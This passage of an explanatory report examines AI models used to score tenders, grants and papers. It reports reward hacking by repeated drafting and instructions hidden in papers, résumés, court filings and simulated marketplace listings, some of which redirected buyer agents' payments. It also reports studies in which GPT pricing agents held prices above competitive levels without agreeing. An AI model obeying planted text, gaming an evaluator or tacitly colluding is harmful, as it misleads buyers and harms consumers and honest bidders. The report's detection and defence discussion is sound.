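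More drafts help, but slowly: a hundred would bring the gain on a perfect copy to 12.5 points, of which 4.5 are real. That assumes normally distributed errors, and real errors may be more lopsided. For example, a model might hugely overrate the occasional draft that claims experience the firm lacks, and a bidder who generates enough drafts will eventually find one. AI developers use the same procedure to pick a chatbot's best answer, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the finding that true performance first rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a mathematical account of the threshold beyond which further selection stops improving real quality, so that a bidder who goes past it submits a worse proposal with a higher score.

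Repeated drafting can also benefit buyers. If every bidder redrafted its bid using an equally good copy of the evaluator model, the inflated marks would roughly cancel out and the buyer would keep the real improvement. Firms with a worse copy, or none, lose out.

### Repackaged research papers

The closest measured case comes from academic peer review. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that has a model review a paper, revises the paper's presentation in response, and keeps the revision only if the reviews improve. The system runs for up to eight rounds and may not change the experiments, figures, equations or results.

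Across three reviewer models, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. Scores from repeated reviews of the same paper typically varied by less than 0.3 points. Most of the gain came from rewriting repeatedly. On a subset of papers reviewed by Claude Sonnet 4, a single rewrite raised scores by 0.33 points, compared with 1.53 for the full search.

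Polishing sentences had fairly little effect. Changing how the reviewer judged the work's contribution, for instance by repositioning the work against earlier research, was more effective. One paper reported tests on only two datasets, which the reviewer criticized. When the revised version described the two datasets as complementary, the reviewer listed this as a strength, and the score rose from 3 to 6. A builder with only two past hospital projects could try describing them as complementary too.

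Yang and colleagues say that the scientific content stayed the same, but in their own check it counted as preserved in only 20 of 30 pairs of versions. Three people compared the pairs without knowing which version was the original. The main claims had changed most, so some of the gain probably came from claiming more. Claiming more in a tender can be costly, because a promise in the winning proposal usually becomes part of the contract. Scores for papers with concrete gaps in their evidence levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

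On a smaller set of papers, the gain was 1.42 points when the system used the same model as the reviewer. With a different model it averaged 0.88 points, or 62% as much. A correlation of about 0.4 would have the same effect in the sixteen-draft example. The gain varied widely between pairs of models, from 0.13 to 1.93 points.

### Secret and rotating models

A buyer can make copying harder by keeping its evaluator model secret or changing it between tenders. Judging by these results, that would remove a useful part of the gain but leave more than half.

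Keeping the model secret makes the tender less transparent. Buyers must publish their criteria, and if a model consistently gives higher marks to long risk registers, their length is in effect an unpublished criterion. Bidders who don't know which model is used can't test for this bias or object to it before the deadline. Secrecy also gives a corrupt official something to sell. If honest bidders have copies with a correlation of 0.5 and one firm learns the model's name and instructions, that firm gains 2.8 marks out of 100, or 1.7 of the 60 quality points, which is several times B's winning margin over A.

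The buyer would do better to publish a list of acceptable models and draw one at random after the deadline, in front of witnesses, so that nobody could know the choice early enough to leak it. The buyer would use the chosen model for every bid and keep the records in case of a challenge. But it would have to test every model on the list beforehand, and in a close contest the draw could decide the winner. Averaging the marks from all the listed models would remove the element of chance, but it would cost more and give somewhat less protection, since bidders could practise on the whole panel.

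### Length, tone and unsupported claims

Bidders may also try tricks that have worked on model judges before, such as padding an answer, but some of these no longer work. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They then made changes that should not affect the verdict and measured how much more often it changed than when they asked the same question again.

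Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts from the five newer models, compared with 21 and 37 for two older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding, but all five newer models marked it down, sometimes so heavily that they switched to the worse answer. None showed a clear bias towards an answer that most people were said to prefer. Emotional tone and invented citations still swayed them, and adding a citation to the better answer could count against it. Marking down those citations may be good judgement, since some were implausible, and the emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear. The study tested choices between pairs of answers, so it gives only indirect evidence about scoring against criteria.

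The direction of a bias can also depend on the model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama preferred answers with added filler, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o showed little preference. A bidder who pads a proposal for an unknown evaluator therefore can't know whether the padding will help or hurt. A bidder who tests repeated drafts against a good copy of the evaluator doesn't need to know its biases, because they can see from the scores what works.

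Sounding confident may be a more reliable way for bidders to raise their scores. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites research in which model judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not, and other work in which models preferred eloquent answers to more accurate ones. An honest contractor who writes that a road should reopen in six weeks if the ground is dry could therefore score lower than a rival who promises six weeks without conditions, although the buyer learns less about the risk from the rival's bid.

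Empty content can also help a bidder. Belden cites a 2026 experiment in which self-promotion that added no qualifications could, under some conditions, lift a weaker job candidate above a stronger one. In another experiment he cites, models recommended products more often when sellers described the existing price as a discount, averaging about 26%, than when the price really fell by half. A formula that converts price into points partly protects public tenders, but a private buyer who asks a model which offer is the best value lacks this protection.

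Belden also describes a contract for which the client had requested exit points. A model praised these as a significant advantage, but the conditions attached made them extremely hard to use. This is only one anecdote, but bidders could easily exploit this kind of mistake.

Buyers with hundreds of bids may be drawn to the lower price of typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues found these models 37 times cheaper at the median than the 2026 language models, but also more biased. Five of the eight they tested sided with the answer that a majority was said to favour. A bidder can also see small improvements in a probability that a mark from 0 to 5 would hide, which makes repeated drafting easier. The two kinds of model tended to change their verdicts on the same items, so a bidder might be able to test drafts on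 a cheap judge even if the buyer uses an expensive one.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Sellers can exploit a model further when it also does the buying. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which models acted for both buyers and sellers. Each buyer agent had a request, such as certain dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. It could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay. A purchase had value only if it met every requirement, and the customer's benefit was that value minus the price. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors.

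Depending on the model and market, the buyer agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, but it still chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

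A sealed tender removes the advantage of bidding quickly, because the buyer opens all bids together after the deadline. Speed matters more in small purchases, where an agent might collect a few quotes and order without holding a tender. The agent's operator can remove the advantage there too by blocking payment until a set time has passed and the agent has compared all the offers.

The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with false credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about rivals, or instructions addressed to the buyer's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more aggressive instructions. Planted instructions often redirected every payment to the cheating business when the buyer's model was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B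 and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and invented reviews also worked well on the two small models.

Newer models may all do better, but a buyer can't assume so, especially if it adapts a small open model to run on its own computers. The buyer can test its model cheaply by adding false credentials and planted instructions to old bids and checking whether the marks change.

### Instructions hidden in research papers

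Planted instructions are easy to spot if people can read them. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their papers, using white or microscopic text that software would extract but a person would not notice. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 papers with hidden instructions for any model reviewing them to give a favourable verdict, in some cases with details of what to praise. *Nature* also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Lrytas' *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), a Lithuanian news report.

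One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the planted text as a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would use an instruction that did not benefit the author. He cites an experiment in which planted text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test such text had no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism.

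The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) declared the practice scientific misconduct. ICML's *Publication Ethics* compares it to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer is not supposed to accept. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers, but did not reject those papers because the conference was about a week away. Instead, they reported the authors to the oversight committee and board.

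*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers used the technique themselves a year later. They hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling a model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They found both phrases in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. The NeurIPS conference also hid prompts. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the AI researcher Sara Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

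In tests of the ICML trap shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. In November, Howard (2026) reported in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* that Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, both solved a quiz question that was invisible on the printed page. These requests were harmless, and models may well be warier of text that asks for a high mark. But current models clearly still read hidden text and sometimes act on it.

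### Hidden text in a tender

No case of hidden instructions in a tender appears to be publicly documented, and Belden knows of no evidence that major software contractors use them. This is weak evidence that bidders don't use them, because bids are usually confidential and buyers will find hidden text only if they look for it.

People have used hidden text in other competitive or adversarial settings. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found it in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés. More than 90% of the hidden text contained no instructions, only extra material such as lists of skills. The equivalent in a tender would be an invisible list of certificates. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais (about $16,000) over a filing whose hidden text asked for superficial scrutiny. The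 court's own AI had flagged it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) reports that a Connecticut court has also sanctioned a litigant over hidden text.

The defence is to make sure the model and the human evaluators read the same text. Extracting a bid's plain text is a good first step because it makes white or tiny letters readable to a person. But any hidden instruction is still in the extracted text, so the buyer must compare that text with the visible page before giving it to the model. One of Zhang and colleagues' detectors looks for signs like very small type or letters close to the background colour, then asks a model whether the text looks deliberate. The other gives a model the page image and the extracted text and asks which text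 is missing from the image. *ResumeShield* (2026) provides a benchmark of nine hiding techniques and counts an attack as successful only if it changes the screening result, which is what a buyer needs to know.

A buyer could go further and give the evaluator model only the text that software recognises in images of the pages, or have bidders type their answers into a plain web form. Either option reduces transparency almost not at all, because the buyer can announce that only visible text counts and send each bidder the text that the model will read. The practical drawbacks are greater, because recognition software can garble a table and a web form excludes diagrams. Some hidden text is also there by accident, such as text left over from a template, so a person should ask the bidder about it before excluding the bid.

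### Records, promises and interviews

Comparing page images with text does not detect a false claim in ordinary type. To catch one, the buyer has to check certificates, accounts and past contracts against outside records, as Zhejiang's system does. If a claim earns no marks until a record confirms it, a bidder gains nothing by trying sixteen ways of phrasing it. The buyer can publish a list of the records it will consult so that bidders can correct mistakes in them. New and foreign firms may appear in few of these records, so the buyer needs to accept other evidence and publish the rules for doing so.

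Records can't confirm that a bidder will keep its promises. Belden suggests asking what prevents the supplier from replacing its "committed" staff, and what the client can do if they leave. A model could list every promise in a bid, along with its conditions and the remedy if the supplier breaks it, and evaluators could score the list before they read the full proposal. Yang and colleagues recommend a similar separation for research papers, scoring the science before the writing and independently of it. Listing the promises should make a tender more transparent, because each bidder can see its list and point out omissions. Evaluators would need to check the list against the bid, because a promise would look stronger than it is if the model missed a condition.

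Interviews and demonstrations test things that a written bid cannot show. For example, a software firm can run its product on the buyer's own data. Bidders can use a chatbot to rehearse for an interview, but follow-up questions will usually show whether they understand their own plan.

These methods reduce transparency the most. A conversation leaves more room for favouritism than a written answer, and a losing bidder can't challenge one that nobody recorded. The buyer should therefore publish the topics and the marking scale, record every session and ask all the finalists the same main questions. Drawing the exact questions at random from a large bank on the morning of the interviews makes it harder for bidders to prepare polished answers and for an official to leak the questions to a friend.

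## Proposals that read alike

Buyers may need interviews and record checks even when nobody games the evaluation, because honest bidders who draft with similar models may submit proposals too alike to rank. Beriro's *AI and procurement* warns that bidders working from the same tender documents may give their models much the same criteria, which could make their answers very similar or even identical. Federal News Network's *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a commentary from the US contracting trade, describes written proposals as a minimum expectation that no longer gives a bidder an advantage.

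These are separate claims, since proposals can all be good and still describe different plans. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that Maria Leptin, president of the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, fears a worse outcome, in which many applications are both similar and empty.

Beriro and Leptin are both making predictions. Nobody appears to have measured whether rival bids in real tenders have grown more alike, probably because losing bids usually stay confidential. Researchers have measured something similar in grant applications.

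### Grant applications and last year's winners

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, obtained about 5,700 applications that two American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including unsuccessful ones. They added about 131,000 awards from public records. To estimate how much a model had contributed to each abstract, they compared its vocabulary with that of abstracts from 2021 and of GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. They then converted each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before.

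When the same researcher relied more on a model, the project was closer to recently funded work. Among NSF awards, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of model use was associated with a drop of about 5 percentile points in distinctiveness, so a project that would have been more distinctive than half of its peers was more distinctive than about 45% of them. Among NIH awards, the drop was about 4 points. Drops of this size leave proposals far from identical.

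Style alone probably doesn't explain the drop. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts, the average distance hardly changed. But researchers may use a model more often for their safer projects, in which case the model didn't cause the convergence. The study also compared applications with past winners, not with rival applications, although applications that all move towards the same centre usually end up closer together.

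Applicants had little reason to avoid using language models. At NIH, heavier use was associated with about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of funding, and at NSF there was no clear difference.

All the bidders in a tender answer the same questions about the same building, whereas scientists choose their own topics, so bids already have less room to differ.

### Fifty answers to the same request

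In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar language models' answers are when everyone makes the same request. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They then compared the embeddings of the answers on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction and unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

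When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked to describe slim iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

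The similarity figures partly reflect shared topic and format rather than shared ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same request have these in common even when their ideas differ. In that paper, pairs of answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. The bottom of the range for different models is therefore about what one would expect without any convergence of ideas. There is still some convergence, because the same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Neither study collected human answers, so the results don't show how much more alike models are than people.

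Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. This result doesn't depend on embeddings, though time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. If twenty builders ask their chatbots how to keep residents informed during roadworks, most may well propose a newsletter and a named liaison officer, and evaluators would then read much the same plan in slightly different words.

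The requests in these experiments were about a sentence long and contained no facts about a particular firm. A real bidder can give the model its staff list, past contracts and the site survey, and the more of this it supplies, the less the experiments apply.

### 5.8 million bids on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com, an online market for short contracts, provides evidence from real competitions. A bid there is a written proposal and a price, as in a tender. In April 2023 the site gave subscribers on its higher plans a tool that wrote the proposal with one click. Buyers couldn't see who had used it.

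Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids for web programming and marketing jobs before and after the tool's launch. They scored how well each proposal fitted the job by comparing its words with those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. Using the tool raised this score by 1.31 standard deviations, roughly enough to lift an average proposal above 90% of the others. Weaker writers gained the most, so the gap between good and bad proposals narrowed.

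Individual proposals improved, but buyers could learn less from them. The correlation between how well a proposal fitted the job and whether the buyer invited the bidder to talk fell by 52%, and it fell even for proposals written without the tool. The drop was larger among buyers who had recently hired for the same kind of work. Cui and colleagues didn't measure how similar the proposals were, but proposals that all borrow more words from the same job post will probably also share more words with each other.

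Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated that before language models were common, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances on the same site as much as cutting the price by $26. Bids on these jobs ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to finish the job. After language models became common, tailoring no longer predicted whether the job got done.

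They then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. The most able fifth of workers won 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, because more able workers tended to have higher costs and lost out on price. Wages fell by 5%. Buyers were very slightly better off, since lower prices more than made up for weaker workers. The simulation assumes that proposals lose all their information, and Cui and colleagues found no change in prices or hiring in the first five months of the real tool. A buyer of hospital cleaning or flood defences would also have more to lose from a weak supplier than a buyer of a $100 website.

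### When A and B both score 50

In the example from the first section, bidder B won by 88.4 to 88.0 because its proposal scored 52 out of 60 against A's 48. Suppose both firms now draft with similar models, and both proposals score 50.

| | Quality score (of 60) | Price | Price points (of 40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 50 | £1.00m | 40.0 | 90.0 |
| Bidder B | 50 | £1.10m | 36.4 | 86.4 |

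A wins by 3.6 points. When quality scores are equal, the cheapest bid always wins, so B would have to bid below £1.00m to get the contract.

This hurts the buyer if B's four extra points reflected a better plan, because the buyer saves £100,000 but gives up quality worth about £111,000 under its own scoring rule. If the points reflected only better writing, the buyer benefits, because it saves £100,000 without giving up a better plan.

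The loss in the first case could grow over time. If B charges more because it employs an experienced site manager, and her experience no longer raises its score, B has a good reason to use a cheaper manager next time.

Marking errors also matter more when scores bunch together. Suppose two firms offer the same price and their quality scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. If one proposal's true quality is 4 points higher, the weaker proposal wins about 8% of the time. If drafting models shrink that gap to 1 point, the weaker proposal wins about 36% of the time, even if the firms themselves differ as much as before.

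Real errors are large. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, two human reviewers of the same British application correlated at only 0.24 on average, and two panel members at 0.38. Treat each reviewer's mark as the application's quality plus an independent error. A correlation of 0.24 then means that quality accounts for 24% of the variance in marks and error for the other 76%. If drafting models halved the spread in quality, its variance would fall to a quarter, from 0.24 to 0.06, and the correlation would be

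0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.76) ≈ 0.07

The funder would need to average four reviewers to get the reliability that one used to provide.

Beriro advises using very skilled evaluators and a scoring method that allows for quite nuanced differences. Skilled evaluators should help, but a finer scale helps only if they can see those differences. If they can't, marking out of 100 instead of 5 breaks ties at random and makes the scores look more precise than they are.

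### More applications for fewer grants

Finding four times as many reviewers would already be hard, and easier drafting may also bring in more applications. The ERC's latest call for early-career researchers drew 7,710 applications, 60% more than the 4,807 reported for the previous call in UKRO's *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition* (2026). The ERC expects to fund 373 of them, or 4.8%, compared with 8.8% a year earlier. Even with the previous year's 421 grants, the rate would have fallen to 5.5%.

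Language models are only one possible cause of the rise in applications. The ERC had just extended eligibility for the call from seven to ten years after the doctorate, and national budget cuts are pushing more researchers to apply. The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026) reports that applications for the ERC's grants to established researchers rose 37% over two years. The rule change can't explain that rise, but the budget cuts might. The ERC can't say how much of the new text language models wrote.

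Whatever the cause, some panels now face more than 250 proposals, up from 50 to 150, and the ERC no longer requires them to discuss every project in depth. Reviewers may therefore have less time for each proposal just as proposals are becoming harder to tell apart.

NIH has better evidence that AI was responsible, at least for the extreme cases. NIH (2025) found that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. Since September 2025 it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each investigator, and it doesn't treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original ideas. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), only 1.3% of applicants had sent more than six in 2024. The cap stops extreme cases but not a general increase, because if everyone went from one application to two, the total would double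 and nobody would reach the limit.

A yearly cap on submissions suits tenders even less, because each firm normally submits only one bid per tender and a cap would hurt small builders who rely on dozens of minor contracts. It also isn't clear that tenders generally attract too many bids, as Loopio's survey found no surge among professional bid teams. Where a buyer does receive too many, it can check qualifications first and invite only some firms to write a full proposal.

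The British research funder UKRI announced eight measures in September 2026, including interviews for higher-risk awards and a first sift by its own staff. It was more cautious about AI, and planned to start by comparing a model's outputs with decisions it had already made. Two weeks later, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had eliminated half the applications in a cybersecurity call before any person read them. *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026), also in Times Higher Education, reported that CRANE, the body responsible for the call, agreed after a backlash to look at all of them again. A buyer who uses a model to eliminate bids can expect similar complaints, probably involving lawyers.

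### Small firms and specific answers

Smaller differences between proposals can benefit small firms. A large contractor can keep a team of bid writers, while the owner of a five-person firm writes proposals in the evening. A drafting model gives the owner much of the help a team would provide, and the Freelancer.com results suggest that weak writers gain the most. If the old quality scores partly reflected the size of the bid team, more equal scores are fairer.

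Firms with something specific to say can also keep their bids distinct. For example, a tender may ask how a firm will keep a hospital ward open during building work. A model given only the question will write that the firm will minimise disruption and communicate with staff. A firm that has done such work before can have the model write that the firm will close the lift only between 10pm and 5am, as it did on a named ward in 2024, and include the ward manager's phone number.

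There is some evidence that editing the generated draft helps workers get job offers. Among proposals written with the Freelancer.com tool, Cui and colleagues found that one standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two thirds of the average rate. They compared proposals by the same worker, but workers may edit more when a job suits them. Most users submitted the draft with little or no change. Those who edited tended to have written well before the tool existed, so they may regain some of their earlier advantage.

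Asking the model for something unusual also helps, since Schaeffer and colleagues found that different prompts reliably produced more varied answers. But a bidder may not want variety. The NIH applications that relied most on language models were more similar to past winners and did slightly better, and a firm has reason to propose what won last time.

Buyers have more control than bidders over how alike proposals read. A buyer who asks bidders to "describe your approach to safety" tends to get the same answer from everyone. Asking them to "describe the last serious accident on a site your proposed manager ran, and what she changed afterwards" draws distinct answers that the buyer can check. Distinct answers would also make it easier to interpret a shared passage. Investigators may treat such a passage as a sign of bid rigging, but it can also appear innocently when bidders use the same drafting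 tool.

### Who gains from track records and interviews

Buyers on Freelancer.com adapted quickly. As proposals became less informative, the correlation between a worker's reputation score and an invitation to talk rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues note that this may favour established workers over newcomers.

It may not serve buyers very well either. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics buyers could see, including reputation on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that proposals used to reveal. Records of large public contracts are probably more informative than star ratings because they can show delays and cost overruns. But they describe the firm as it was, and the people who did the work may have left.

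A new firm needs a track record to win contracts but can only build one by winning them. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes the same trap in research. A project on news systems in a widely used language arrives with data and early results, while one on a small language may need a year to produce them. If readiness keeps deciding who gets funded, the small language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. In tendering, this trap eventually hurts the buyer too, because fewer firms stay in the market and a small group can more easily keep prices high.

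Buyers can reduce the effect by counting the experience of the people who will do the work, wherever they gained it, and by splitting off small lots where a new firm can prove itself.

Demonstrations favour suppliers with a finished product and money to spend on preparing the demonstration. They work well for software but hardly at all for a bridge. The current supplier also has an advantage if the test uses the buyer's data, because it already knows that data. Paying each finalist a fixed fee would help smaller firms take part.

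Interviews favour people who speak well, and a large firm can send a polished sales team that will never visit the site. A buyer can insist on meeting the proposed manager instead. In a small firm, that manager may well be the owner, who knows the job best and could do very well in the interview.

Neither method works with hundreds of bidders. Giving each of the 288 firms in the Shangyu river tender a two-hour interview with three evaluators would take 1,728 hours of staff time, about a year's work for one person. Interviewing five finalists would take 30 hours, but the buyer would first have to choose them. Choosing on written proposals that all read alike would be close to random, and choosing on past contracts would exclude newcomers before the interviews. A buyer could reserve one or two of the five places for qualified firms with short records, if the law allowed it and the buyer announced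 it in the tender documents.

Interviews can change the result even when they carry little weight. Suppose the buyer moves 10 of the 60 quality points to an interview, and A and B score the same on the remaining 50. If B's site manager scores 9 and A's scores 5, B wins by 0.4 points, the same margin as before the proposals converged.

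## Pricing agents that reach high prices without agreeing

When proposals score alike, price decides the award, so it matters more whether bidders compete on price. Firms that let software set their prices may stop competing without anybody intending it. In simulated markets, pricing agents (programs that each set one firm's price) have repeatedly settled on prices above the competitive benchmark without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

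*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed this with Q-learning, a simple method that involves no language. A Q-learning program keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the firms' previous prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, then uses the profit it made to update the estimate for the price it chose. These programs consistently learned to charge high prices. When one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to the high level.

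There were two reasons to doubt that Q-learning agents would reach high prices outside a simulation. They need a very long training period, during which a firm would lose money, and competitors can exploit the trained agents. Language models avoid the first problem because their developers have already trained them.

### Two sellers and 300 rounds

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same kind of market, and in 2026 they added a test with a newer model. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. In each of 300 rounds, both set a price at the same time. The cheaper firm sells more, but some customers stay with the dearer one and some buy nothing. Firm 1's share of the market is

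e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per round:

| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive benchmark) | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92 (monopoly price) | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Firm 1 charges $1.66, firm 2 charges $1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

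At $1.47, neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. At $1.92, the two together earn as much as a monopolist who owned both, but each could earn more for a round by undercutting the other.

A separate agent, running on a 2023 version of GPT-4, set each firm's price. The model keeps no memory between rounds, so the software gave it a new text each time. The text contained a general instruction, the unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. It also included two notes that the agent had written in the previous round, one on its plans and one on its insights about pricing. The agent replied with its reasoning, new versions of both notes and a price. The text did not include the demand formula or mention that the competitor was a computer.

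In a simpler test with a single seller, the agent found the best price in all 12 runs when it could read its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the software erased them.

### A few words of instruction

All the agents' top priority was to maximise the firm's long-run profit. One version of the instructions, called the profit text here, also told them not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The other, the volume text, allowed risky or aggressive experiments and reminded them that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither text mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

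Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times and measured prices over the last 50 rounds. With the volume text, the average price was $1.69, about 15% above the competitive benchmark. With the profit text, prices were substantially higher, exceeding the monopoly price in some runs, and the firms' combined profit came close to the maximum.

The extra fact about demand in the volume text does not seem to explain the gap. The researchers asked agents given each text whether pricing below the competitor typically sells more, and the answer was yes 20 times out of 20 under both texts. The wording apparently changed what the agents emphasised rather than the information they could draw on.

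When one agent had the profit text and the other had the volume text, both priced above the benchmark, but the agent with the volume text charged less and earned more. Firms that notice this have a reason to switch to the volume text, which would lower prices somewhat.

Economic theory suggests another remedy, which is to make the agents care less about future profit so that they have less to fear from retaliation. Fish and colleagues changed the volume text to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price hardly moved, at $1.685 compared with $1.689, yet the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. The researchers speculate that even telling a model to discount the future may draw its attention to the future.

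A rerun in February 2026 used GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, with the profit text. The average price was $1.79 and the median $1.72, so the effect persisted after two years of progress. Asking the model about its intentions is not a safeguard. ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help them collude with other sellers, but a firm that got this answer could still, in good faith, adopt an agent that keeps prices high.

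### Plans that warn against price wars

Because the agents wrote down their plans, the researchers could look in them for the reasons behind the high prices. They split the plans from the main experiment into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and the profit text produced about 60% of them.

An agent's stated reasons may not drive its prices, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 such trials, prices rose by 3.9 cents on average. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered them by 3.8 cents. Because both tests erased the insights, the difference in prices shows that the content of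 the plans affects the price.

The effect is modest, though. Under the volume text, a warning about price wars added 5.8 cents, while prices in those runs ended about 22 cents above the benchmark. Explicit warnings were also rare, making up fewer than 3 in every 1,000 sentences. Under the profit text, a warning added only 2 cents, perhaps because agents with this text were already avoiding price cuts without saying so.

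The agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. Under the profit text, a 10-cent cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round, and under the volume text with a cut of 0.2 cents. Prices were also sticky, so the reaction lasted several rounds. Even so, by these estimates, if a firm permanently cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66, its rival would eventually cut its own by only about 5 cents. The firm would then earn about 39 per round instead of 34.

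Undercutting would therefore have been profitable, unless a large price cut provokes a much stronger reaction than the small cuts that make up most of the data. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly because they expected a price war that their rival might never have started. This is good news for buyers, because a bidder that cuts its price may find that its rival doesn't retaliate. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, had learned from experience that price cuts lead to punishment.

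### The auction experiment

In the test closest to tendering, two GPT-4 agents bid in repeated auctions for the same kind of item, which is worth the same amount, *v*, to both. The higher bidder wins and pays its own bid, and a random draw settles ties. If both agents compete fully, they bid *v* and make no profit, because a lower bid would let the other agent win by bidding slightly more.

After each round, the agents learned whether they had won and the lowest bid that would have won. They could see this information for the last 100 rounds, along with their own bids, payments and profits. As in the pricing experiment, they wrote plans and insights for the next round.

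In both instruction texts, Fish and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit and to explore different strategies, including risky or aggressive ones. The texts differed only in one clause. In one text, they added that lower bids reduce payments and so raise profits when the agent wins. In the other, they added that higher bids make winning more likely. They ran each version 12 times for 300 rounds, with *v* set at 1, 3.2 or 10.

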